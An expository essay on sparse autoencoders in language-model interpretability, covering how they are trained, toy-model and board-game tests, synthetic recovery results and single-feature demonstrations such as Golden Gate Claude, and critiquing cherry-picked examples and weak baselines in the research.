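# How Convenient Experiments Shaped the Claims Made for Sparse Autoencoder Features

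## What sparse autoencoder features are and what was claimed for them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items from a very large list. Researchers hope that each item stands for one concept a person would recognise, such as Arabic script or a bug in a program. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) called SAEs and their close relatives the field's most popular methods for taking a network apart without labelled data. Within months, several teams were reporting that simpler tools did the same jobs as well or better.

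### Neurons, directions and superposition

A present-day language model (a transformer) splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. The model's layers change this vector in turn, and the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Neurons sit inside the layers, in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each neuron's activation is a single number, and the neuron "fires" when that number is above zero.

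Many neurons in language models respond to more than one thing, which makes the models harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit with a single meaning monosemantic.

One explanation is superposition. A network may store more features (concepts it represents) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this can happen. They trained a tiny network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was rarely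 present, the network stored more than two, with some interference between them. They wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, whereas superposition is a hypothesis about how a network stores information. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two and traces the neuron observations back to 2013 work on vision models. Bricken and colleagues gave an example of polysemanticity without superposition. Their model has a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, exactly one of which is present at a time, and each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although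 nothing is in superposition.

### How the autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions, the task is to recover those directions without knowing in advance what they are or how many exist. An SAE attempts this with an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a long list h of mostly zero values, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from that list:

h = f(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

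x′ = W_D h + b_D

Here W_E and W_D are matrices of learned weights, and b_E and b_D are learned constants. The function f is typically a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of h is the activation of one latent, and the corresponding column of W_D is that latent's direction, d. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Many papers call the latents "features", but as Sharkey and colleagues note, that word already has several other meanings. Calling latents "features" also presumes that an SAE's units match the concepts the model represents.

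Training adjusts the weights to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |h_i|

The first term measures how far the copy x′ is from the original. The second penalises activity among the latents, and λ sets how heavily. The directions usually have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing x′, by shrinking every latent's value and lengthening its direction to match.

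In an invented example, a layer has two neurons, and its SAE has three latents and both constants set to zero. The latents' directions are (1, 0) for Arabic script, (0.6, 0.8) for legal language and (−1, 0) for DNA sequences. When the model reads a contract in Arabic, the activation vector is x = (2.2, 1.6). The encoder's weights for the Arabic latent are (1, −0.75), which give 2.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 1. The weights for the legal latent are (0, 1.25), which give 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. The weights for the DNA latent are (−1, 0), which give −2.2, and the ReLU replaces this with 0. The decoder then adds 1 × (1, 0) and 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to get (2.2, 1.6), which is exactly x. The SAE has separated the two concepts, which both contribute to the first neuron's value of 2.2.

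In the same example, training trades accuracy for a smaller penalty. With λ = 0.1, the exact copy has a loss of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Lowering the Arabic latent from 1 to 0.95 introduces an error of 0.0025 but cuts the penalty to 0.295, so the total falls to 0.2975. Training thus pushes latents below their proper values, a known defect that *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) calls shrinkage. A single latent for "contracts in Arabic", pointing straight along x, would reduce the loss further, to 0.272, because it needs a value of only 2.72. The penalty can therefore favor a narrow combined latent over two general ones. Sharkey and colleagues describe how this leads to one latent for every data point if the dictionary keeps growing and the latents keep getting sparser.

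Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and the dictionary they studied most had 4,096 latents. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. They had no principled way of knowing whether this was a good balance between sparsity and reconstruction, because the loss is only a stand-in for interpretability.

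Training does not label the latents. Each latent is a number that is above zero on some text, and a person or a language model has to look at that text and propose a meaning. Nearly every dispute about SAEs concerns how to check the proposed meaning and what follows if it is right.

### Steering and probing

Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. In the simplest version, the researcher replaces an activation x with x + αd, where d is the decoder direction of a latent and α sets the strength. Templeton and colleagues used a variant called clamping, in which they held a latent at a chosen value, often several times the highest they had seen in ordinary text. Clamping was used to make Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

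A linear probe is a much older and simpler tool. The researcher collects activations from examples with and without some concept, labels them, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that, for an activation x, w·x + b is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is not. Each concept needs its own labelled dataset. An SAE takes far more compute to train, but it needs no labels and produces millions of candidate directions at once, including some for concepts nobody had thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues gave this as the main reason to prefer SAEs.

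### Four claims

Enthusiasm for SAEs attached to four different claims, which run roughly from weak to strong:

1. Some latents are readable: a person can say what they stand for and be right.
2. Most latents are readable.
3. Latents are the units with which the model itself computes.
4. Latents beat simpler tools on useful tasks.

A few good cases are enough to establish that some latents are readable, provided each survives checking. Bricken and colleagues asked whether the concept is present when the latent fires, whether the latent fires when the concept is present, and whether the latent changes the output in a fitting way. Their latent for Arabic script does well on the first test, since Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which it is active but only 0.13% of the training tokens. The latent has gaps on the second test. For instance, it misses some cases of the prefix "al-",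 where another latent fires instead. When the researchers forced the latent to its maximum, the model's text changed in the way they expected. These results establish that this latent is readable, but they are not evidence about the other 4,095. Templeton and colleagues likewise presented their first four examples as proof only that readable latents exist.

To show that *most* latents are readable, researchers need a random sample, scored across weak as well as strong activations by someone who does not know which items come from the SAE. They also need to make clear which latents they are counting, since many may never fire. Bricken and colleagues, who did argue that the typical latent is interpretable, first set aside 460 of their 4,096 latents because these never or almost never fired. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that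 they stayed silent over ten million tokens. Counting all latents equally may be the wrong approach anyway, since most could be readable while those that matter most to the model are not. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents contributing most to the model's computation were systematically less interpretable and more redundant.

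Researchers more often hoped than asserted that SAE latents were the model's own units. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, assumed in their mathematical setup that activations are sums of unknown "ground truth network features", which the dictionary should recover. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features. The claim would be supported if the model ran nearly as well on the SAE's reconstructions as on its real activations, if much the same latents appeared whatever data the SAE was trained on, and if readable latents did not appear in a network with random weights. By the time of Sharkey and colleagues' review, there was evidence against the first two conditions. When OpenAI researchers ran GPT-4 on reconstructions from a dictionary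 with 16 million latents, its performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. SAEs trained on chat data had good latents for refusing harmful requests, but those trained on general text did not.

Showing that SAEs are useful requires comparing them with other methods. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, in an update by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, proposed testing SAEs against well-built versions of simpler methods on downstream tasks, meaning tasks that can be described without mentioning interpretability, such as spotting harmful requests. SAEs could be useful even if their latents are not the model's true units. The same researchers doubted that a canonical set of "true concepts" exists, and thought a decent approximation might be enough. A readable latent is not necessarily useful, since it can have a clear meaning and still not help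 with any task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, called for rigorous tests against strong baselines. The early evidence of usefulness was limited, they observed, because each promising result they knew of came from a detailed study of a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour.

### The convenient habits

Testing an SAE thoroughly takes a lot of resources, and much of the early work reduced them in one or more of six ways. The first was to use small models. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models whose residual streams have only 512 and 1,024 dimensions, which kept the SAEs small too. Templeton and colleagues, who studied the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet, thought that finding all of its features would probably take much more computing power than training the model had.

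A second simplification was to study only one layer. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer because it probably contains fewer features, so a small dictionary may cover them, and because it takes little compute to train for a very long time. A latent's effect on the output is also close to linear in such a model, which makes it easy to calculate. They added that this near-linearity might make the results less likely to hold in deeper models, though work by others on multilayer models reassured them. Templeton and colleagues studied a large model but only its middle layer, partly because the residual stream is narrower than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with.

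Choosing to show latents that are easy to test saves a different kind of work. Bricken and colleagues described the latents in their detailed studies as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". Arabic script, for example, occupies known blocks of Unicode, so a short program can check millions of tokens for it, but no such program exists for text about fantasy games, which they gave as an example of a latent that would have been hard to test.

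Top-activating examples are the snippets of text on which a latent activates most strongly. A computer can find them by sorting, and a reader can look over twenty quickly. Templeton and colleagues drew the examples in their paper from the top twenty inputs for each latent, with random samples available in one click. But a latent also looks most specific to one concept at its strongest activations. For the Arabic latent, 98% of the tokens with strong activations were in Arabic script, compared with 25% of those where it was barely active. Bricken and colleagues warned that many polysemantic neurons also appear to have one meaning when a reader looks only at their top examples.

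Automated scores that take less work replaced human raters. Bricken and colleagues had a person rate samples from across the whole range of activations, which was so laborious that they stopped at 412 ratings, covering 162 latents and neurons. In auto-interp scoring, a language model writes a description of a latent and then uses it to predict where the latent will fire on new text. The score measures how well the predictions match the latent's actual activations. Cunningham and colleagues chose this method because it can handle thousands of latents.

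The last habit was to omit baselines or build weak ones. Building a good baseline is almost a second project, since it requires collecting labelled data and tuning settings, and it will most likely make the new method look less impressive. Templeton and colleagues did compare latents with simple probes in a few case studies, and the latents did better. They had built the probes from the same handful of examples they used to find the latents. They acknowledged that they had not compared steering methods rigorously, since their aim was to show that latents have the expected effects. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs misled the researchers several times, and that each time the advantage vanished once they had worked hard enough on the baseline.

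The papers reported most of these limitations, often within a few lines of the result they qualify. Readers could have discounted the evidence, as many of the researchers did, so it is harder to blame overconfidence on the experiments alone.

### From 2022 to 2026

Elhage and colleagues published their toy models in September 2022, and in September and October 2023 Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues reported readable latents in small language models. Templeton and colleagues extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. Anthropic soon moved towards related methods, publishing work in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* on crosscoders, which look for latents shared across layers or models, in October 2024 and on tracing step-by-step computation in March 2025. In early 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple baselines could match SAEs, and that spring Smith and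 colleagues gave fundamental SAE research lower priority after linear probes had outperformed SAEs at detecting harmful intent. In early 2026 Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Around the same time, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features in artificial data while explaining about 71% of the variance. SAEs remain in use, and in October 2026, the month of Zhang and Wang's critique, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* still introduced its latents as "highly monosemantic".

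## Toy models and tasks with known answers

Researchers can check an image classifier against labelled pictures, but they can't check an SAE trained on a language model this way, because nobody has a list of the concepts the model represents. Finding that list is the purpose of the SAE. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single, easily measured number that would show whether their SAE was working, and found nothing satisfactory. Other researchers chose cases where they knew the answer in advance. They generated artificial data from features they chose, and later used networks trained on tasks whose main concepts were easy to list.

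### Superposition in an artificial network

Elhage and colleagues worked with data vectors x of n entries and defined each entry as one feature. An entry is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A small network squeezes x into a shorter vector h of m entries and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the network. Training minimises the sum of I_i(x_i − x_i′)² over all features, where I_i is the importance the researchers assigned to feature i. For comparison, they trained a second network without the ReLU.

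The smallest version has two features and one dimension. The network can store only the first feature, with W = (1, 0), or both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂. If it stores both and x is (0.7, 0), then h is 0.7 and the outputs are ReLU(0.7) = 0.7 and ReLU(−0.7) = 0, both correct. If x is (0.7, 0.5), then h is 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0, both wrong. Storing both features therefore fails only when both are present, which happens 1% of the time at S = 0.9. If the features are equally important, storing both with b at zero gives an average loss of about 0.003, compared with 0.031 for storing one and always guessing the average value of the other. If both features are always present, storing both is worse, with a loss of 0.333 compared with 0.083. The ReLU is essential, because without it the second output in the first example would be −0.7. The network without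 a ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

In the earlier example with five features and two dimensions, the arrangement changed in steps as sparsity rose. At first the network stored only two features, at right angles to each other. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues called the switch into superposition a phase change because the best arrangement jumps from one form to another instead of shifting gradually.

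The data were built on three explicit assumptions: features are rarely present, they outnumber the neurons, and some matter more than others. The set-up also implicitly assumed that separate features exist. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions of a feature and leaned towards a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admitted that this definition was slightly circular. These assumptions are harmless when the aim is to show that superposition can occur, but an experiment whose inputs are lists of separate features cannot show that a language model's activations have the same structure.

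Elhage and colleagues looked for signs that their toy results might carry over to real networks. Their toy networks, like real ones, could have neurons with one meaning and neurons with several (polysemantic neurons) in the same layer. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, where the concepts are presumably rarer, which is consistent with the toy model. However, researchers had already made these observations, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure about the geometry, which in some ways seemed to them "too elegant to be true".

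### Recovering features from artificial data

Elhage and colleagues proposed, as one remedy, searching an ordinary network after training for the directions it uses. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried this in December 2022. Their interim research report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, describes artificial activations made by adding together a few randomly chosen directions at a time, with twice as many directions as dimensions. The researchers made some features more common than others and made some likely to occur together. They then trained an SAE on the sums alone and compared its latents with the directions they had used.

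Their measure of success was the mean max cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For each true feature f_i, the researchers took the best match among the latents' directions d_j, and then averaged over the n features:

MMCS = (1/n) Σ_i max_j cos(f_i, d_j)

With a suitable sparsity penalty, recovery was almost complete. Penalties across nearly a tenfold range worked, as did dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well using directions other than the true ones. That did happen when the penalty was too weak. Other researchers reproduced the toy result in 2023 in *Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*.

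The Conjecture team used the toy data to find three signs of success that they could check in a real network without knowing its true features. Latents began to die when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong, the loss stayed nearly flat across a range of good penalties, and dictionaries of different sizes learned the most similar latents when the smaller one was the right size. But when the team applied the same checks to a six-layer language model, no latents died even in the largest dictionaries, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different latents. The team could not tell whether the SAEs were too small or undertrained, the data were noisy, or the model lacked consistent features to find.

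In April 2023, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* presented toy-data and real-data plots that were much more alike. The real model now had a residual stream of only 16 dimensions. The researchers had also raised the number of features per dimension in the toy data from two to eight, so some of the better match may have come from that change.

Bricken and colleagues then studied a one-layer transformer trained on 100 billion tokens of text, which they described as in some sense the simplest language model that they profoundly did not understand. Earlier work had explained a one-layer model without an MLP, but that approach did not work once an MLP was added. The team trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on the MLP's activations. They chose SAEs partly because a stronger dictionary learning method might find features that the model itself cannot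 access. But they no longer had a list of true features to check against, so they had to judge the latents by inspecting them.

### Chess and Othello

For models trained on board games, some of the features a dictionary should contain are known. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two eight-layer transformers from earlier work. One was trained to continue lists of moves from 16 million human chess games, the other from 20 million random Othello games. The models are given only the moves, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and earlier studies had shown that simple probes can read the position from its activations. Because a program can work out the true position after every move, Karvonen and colleagues could list hundreds of properties that a good dictionary should contain,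 such as "there is a knight on f3", and check each one automatically.

They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. Both use the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the property is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the property is present). Coverage takes the single best latent for each property and averages their F1 scores. Board reconstruction uses every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property, predicts the whole board from those latents, and scores the prediction on new games. The best results for the positions of pieces were:

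| Game and measure | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs clearly found structure that the models had learned in training, since SAEs trained on models with random weights could barely reconstruct a board. The low coverage is compatible with good reconstruction if the latents are accurate but narrow. Suppose four latents each fire on a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and never otherwise. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 score is 0.4, but together they detect every such knight. An SAE like this would contain the information without having a single latent for "knight on f3".

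Linear probes had an advantage because the researchers trained them with labels for exactly these properties. Their scores show that the activations contained the information, so the SAEs' lower scores reflect information lost in the decomposition. The known answers also revealed a difference that the usual measures of SAE quality missed. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on sparsity and reconstruction, but the larger ones did better on coverage and board reconstruction.

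The test was convenient because the rules of a game define its concepts and the models were small, with 512-dimensional residual streams. Karvonen and colleagues simplified it further by using only activations from just before White's move, because the models track "my" and "your" pieces instead of white and black ones. They also chose which properties to score, so a latent for any other chess concept would not raise the score. Many latents tracked only surface details, such as the presence of a particular token. Karvonen and colleagues cautioned that comparable measures for ordinary language would be hard to develop, and that their scores did not measure whether the latents were useful for any downstream task.

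### A known circuit for completing names

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, looked for known answers inside a general language model, GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Some of its attention heads, which move information between tokens, detect which name occurs twice and where. Others use that information to steer attention away from the repeated name, so the remaining name is copied to the output.

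Three attributes describe every sentence in the task: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and the order in which they first appear. Makelov and colleagues used these labels to build supervised dictionaries, with directions for the values of each attribute, and confirmed that the dictionaries worked well. They then used them as a benchmark for SAEs in three tests:

- **Reconstruction.** They replaced activations in the circuit with the dictionary's copies and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right name. They also removed the copy and left only what the dictionary had missed, to see whether the model could still do the task without it.
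- **Control.** They tried to change one attribute, for instance from "Mary" to another name, by removing some active latents and adding others. A search picked the best latents for each sentence, whatever they meant. The standard of comparison was the effect of inserting the activation from a sentence that really contained the other name.
- **Interpretation.** They used F1 scores to match latents to attributes, and checked whether the latents' effects on the model agreed with those meanings.

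The control test is lenient towards SAEs, because a latent can help without having a recognisable meaning. The SAEs contained interpretable latents for the task, but they were still worse than the supervised dictionaries at controlling the model. SAEs trained only on sentences from the task needed fewer changes per edit than those trained on general web text, but they were also worse than the supervised dictionaries.

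Makelov and colleagues also found two ways the task-specific SAEs failed. In "occlusion", an SAE learned the stronger of two relevant attributes and missed the other, even when the other was only slightly weaker. In "over-splitting", an SAE split a binary attribute into many latents with no clear meaning. Both problems also appeared in toy models, which suggests that they are not specific to GPT-2 or to names.

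This test is closer to the intended use of SAEs than a board game, since the model learned from ordinary text. It was practical because earlier researchers had already mapped the circuit and a template can generate unlimited labelled sentences. Few language model behaviours have either advantage. The benchmark also favours concepts that people find natural, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledged that it might not detect a useful dictionary organised differently.

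### How an SAE can reconstruct well and recover little

In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues returned to fully artificial data and made the problem harder. Earlier synthetic studies had typically used about two features per dimension, whereas dictionaries for real models often have 32 or more latents per dimension, so the team put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and average number of active latents, neither of which a researcher studying a real model would know.

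They tested four designs, which differ mainly in how they keep latents sparse. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold that a latent must pass. Matryoshka arranges its latents in a hierarchy. The data came in two versions, one where every feature was equally common and one where a few features were common and most were rare, as seems to happen in practice.

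When the frequencies varied, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

An invented example shows how both numbers can be true. Ten features have directions at right angles to one another, and each adds a vector of length 1 when it is present. One feature is present on 10% of tokens and each of the other nine on 0.4%. A feature that is present with probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, so the common feature contributes 0.09 and the nine rare ones together contribute about 0.036. An SAE that finds only the common feature recovers one feature in ten but explains 0.09/0.126 of the variance, or about 71%. Korznikov and colleagues used a similarly uneven distribution, in which the most frequent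 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity.

Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because the mismatch was even greater when every feature was equally common. The same three designs then explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only three of the 3,200 features. An SAE can reconstruct features it hasn't recovered by combining wrong directions. Suppose a true feature points along (1, 0), and the SAE has latents pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Each has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the feature. But if both have an activation of 5/6, their sum is exactly (1, 0). The reconstruction is perfect although neither latent matches the feature, and it requires only one extra active latent. With 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, an SAE can form many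 such combinations.

TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the equal-frequency data, so the data contained enough information to find them. Korznikov and colleagues suggested that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK was also the best of the four on SynthSAEBench, another synthetic test, with correlated features. With 20 active latents, its mean max cosine similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others, while all four explained at least 77% of the variance. On real language models, however, TopK and the other designs were hardly better than partly random controls, and Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's success had been an artefact of the simple setting.

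### What success on toy data justified

The Conjecture experiment supports the claim that when activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, a simple SAE can find those directions, provided there are not too many features per dimension and the penalty is about right. That gave researchers a good reason to try SAEs on language models, but experiments on artificial data cannot show whether those models meet the conditions.

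There were early reasons for doubt. The Conjecture team suggested that a feature in a real model might be a spread of directions instead of a single one. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* argues that the sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to learn common combinations of features instead of individual ones, as in the earlier example of a single latent for contracts in Arabic. Recovery also depended on the number of features per dimension. It was nearly complete at two per dimension but largely failed for three designs at 32.

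Failure on toy data can be more informative than success if the toy problem is easier than the real one. Korznikov and colleagues argued that theirs was easier because its features were independent, while real features are correlated. But it may have been harder in another respect, because it had one active feature for every five dimensions, while their own SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, used at most one active latent for every seven. Nobody knows the true ratio for a language model. Their narrower conclusion, that high explained variance does not guarantee recovery of the true features, does not depend on the toy data being realistic, because a single counterexample is enough to show it. They presented the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

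That counterexample is also a good argument for toy models, because researchers can check whether a measure of success tracks recovery of the true features only when they know what those features are. Toy experiments are easy to repeat, and they can isolate a cause, as when Makelov and colleagues reproduced occlusion outside GPT-2. Researchers at Anthropic still use toy models. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied a problem they consider central to moving from explanations of single examples to a general account of a model's circuits.

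Conjecture had a policy at the time of publishing "quick, scrappy results", which Sharkey later defended on the grounds that two teams had used the method in parallel within a year. The report had offered "very weak, tentative evidence" that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream held more than 100,000 features. Sharkey wrote that many people seemed to have read too much into the number despite all the qualifications, and that it might have been better to leave it out.

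## Demonstrations built on a single feature

When researchers moved from toy data to language models, they often picked one latent at a time and collected evidence about it. Like a medical case report on a single patient, such a study can establish that something happens, but not how often. Anthropic's two main SAE papers, from 2023 and 2024, both begin with detailed studies of individual latents and then turn to larger samples.

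### Four latents from a small model

Bricken and colleagues gave detailed accounts of latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits). For each kind of text, they mainly studied the latent that was most active on it. They tested whether each latent rarely fires on other text (specificity), fires on most text of the right kind (sensitivity) and affects the model's output. They also checked that no single neuron does the same thing and that an SAE for a second model contains a similar latent.

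To test specificity and sensitivity, they wrote programs that score a string of text s:

log [P(s | context) / P(s)]

The score is positive if s is more probable in that kind of text than in the training data as a whole. For DNA, the program treats the text as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G. The researchers measured how closely each latent's activation followed the score. They then trained a second model from a different random starting point and looked for the most similar latent in that model's dictionary.

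| Latent | Correlation with the program's score | Correlation with the closest latent from the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The low figure for base64 may reflect a fault in the program, which also gives high scores to hexadecimal strings, even though the SAE has a separate latent for those. The DNA latent often fired on real sequences that the program missed because they contained spaces or punctuation. The researchers arrived at these explanations after looking at the disagreements, so the explanations are weaker evidence than a check fixed beforehand. The match between the two models is harder to dismiss, although both models learned from the same data.

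The tests on the model's output are valuable because an SAE learns only from activations, not from what the model does with them, so a latent could reflect a pattern in the text that the model never uses. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. When they forced a latent to its maximum and prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, it produced text that matched the latent's meaning instead of continuing the count. They called these studies an existence proof.

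### The featured latents of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues also started with four latents. Two, from their largest dictionary, stood for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain sciences. The other two, from a dictionary of about a million latents, stood for tourist attractions and transport infrastructure such as tunnels and ferries. The researchers chose latents with straightforward meanings to make automated checks more reliable, and they wrote that the four were not a representative sample.

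The researchers usually found a latent by writing a short prompt about a concept and looking at which latents fired most strongly. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired most strongly. The next four were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Often the strongest latents reflected only punctuation or wording. The researchers then used several prompts, kept the latents that fired on all of them, and dropped any that also fired on contrasting prompts. They used labels written by a language model to see quickly what each candidate might mean.

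Since no short program can recognise a discussion of neuroscience, Templeton and colleagues tested specificity by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each latent, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for a clean match with the description. Strong activations matched the description well, and weaker ones matched it less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transport latent fired weakly on instructions about which holes to put parts through. The researchers suggested that the model may use weak activations for related ideas or for uncertainty, that the SAE may have separated the concepts imperfectly, or that the description may be slightly wrong.

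In "Scaling Monosemanticity", the researchers had more trouble measuring sensitivity and found no rigorous way to do it at scale. Text written to match a description may not be typical of the concept, and a latent may stand for something narrower than its description. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese and Greek. The Golden Gate Bridge latent was the most active on average in every language. It also fired on photographs of the bridge, even though the SAE had learned only from text. However, the researchers had selected the photographs by hand.

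A more thorough case study examined a latent for errors in computer code. The latent fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, so it might have detected typos in general, or only errors in Python. The researchers found that it fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages but not on the misspelled word in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so "errors in code" described it better than "typos in code". When the researchers clamped the latent to three times its maximum activation, the model made up an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum, the model responded to faulty code with the output it would have produced without the fault. The latent may not cover every kind of error, and they suspected that many other latents also help detect errors.

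This study is more convincing than a list of matching examples because the English sentence could have shown that the proposed meaning was too narrow. The researchers ran a similar test on a latent for addition. It fired on a function that calls another function to add two numbers, but not when the second function multiplies them. When they set the latent to five times its maximum, the model output 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, with the explanation that the function adds its inputs.

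Templeton and colleagues asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latents that contributed most to the answer, Sacramento, were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which looks like a chain of reasoning. The researchers called this example "somewhat cherry-picked" and reported that on some other prompts, the same analysis found mostly latents for the input or output words, with no interesting steps in between. They did not report how many prompts they had tried.

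### Golden Gate Claude

To clamp a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, the researchers replaced its activation h_i with a chosen value c and left the rest of the activation vector as it was, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct:

x_new = x + (c − h_i) d_i

Here d_i is the latent's direction. The researchers made this change at every token, typically setting c between −10 and 10 times the latent's highest value in the training data. They suspected that values outside the normal range were necessary because ordinary text activates several related latents together, while clamping changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

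The model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the latent for the bridge was set to ten times its maximum. Days after publishing the paper in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with this latent turned up. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, gives typical replies. When users asked how to spend $10, the chatbot recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. It was likely to describe the bridge when asked what it imagined it looked like. A recipe preserved by the software developer Simon Willison (2024) includes instructions to wipe away any fog and pour warm chocolate over a "bridge/brick combination". A notice warned users not to expect reasonable answers, and the chatbot went offline after about 24 hours.

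The demonstration is good evidence that the latent's direction is related to the bridge. The researchers inferred the latent's meaning from text that activates it, then tested that interpretation in conversations where the latent would normally be inactive. An unrelated direction would be unlikely to produce such consistent results.

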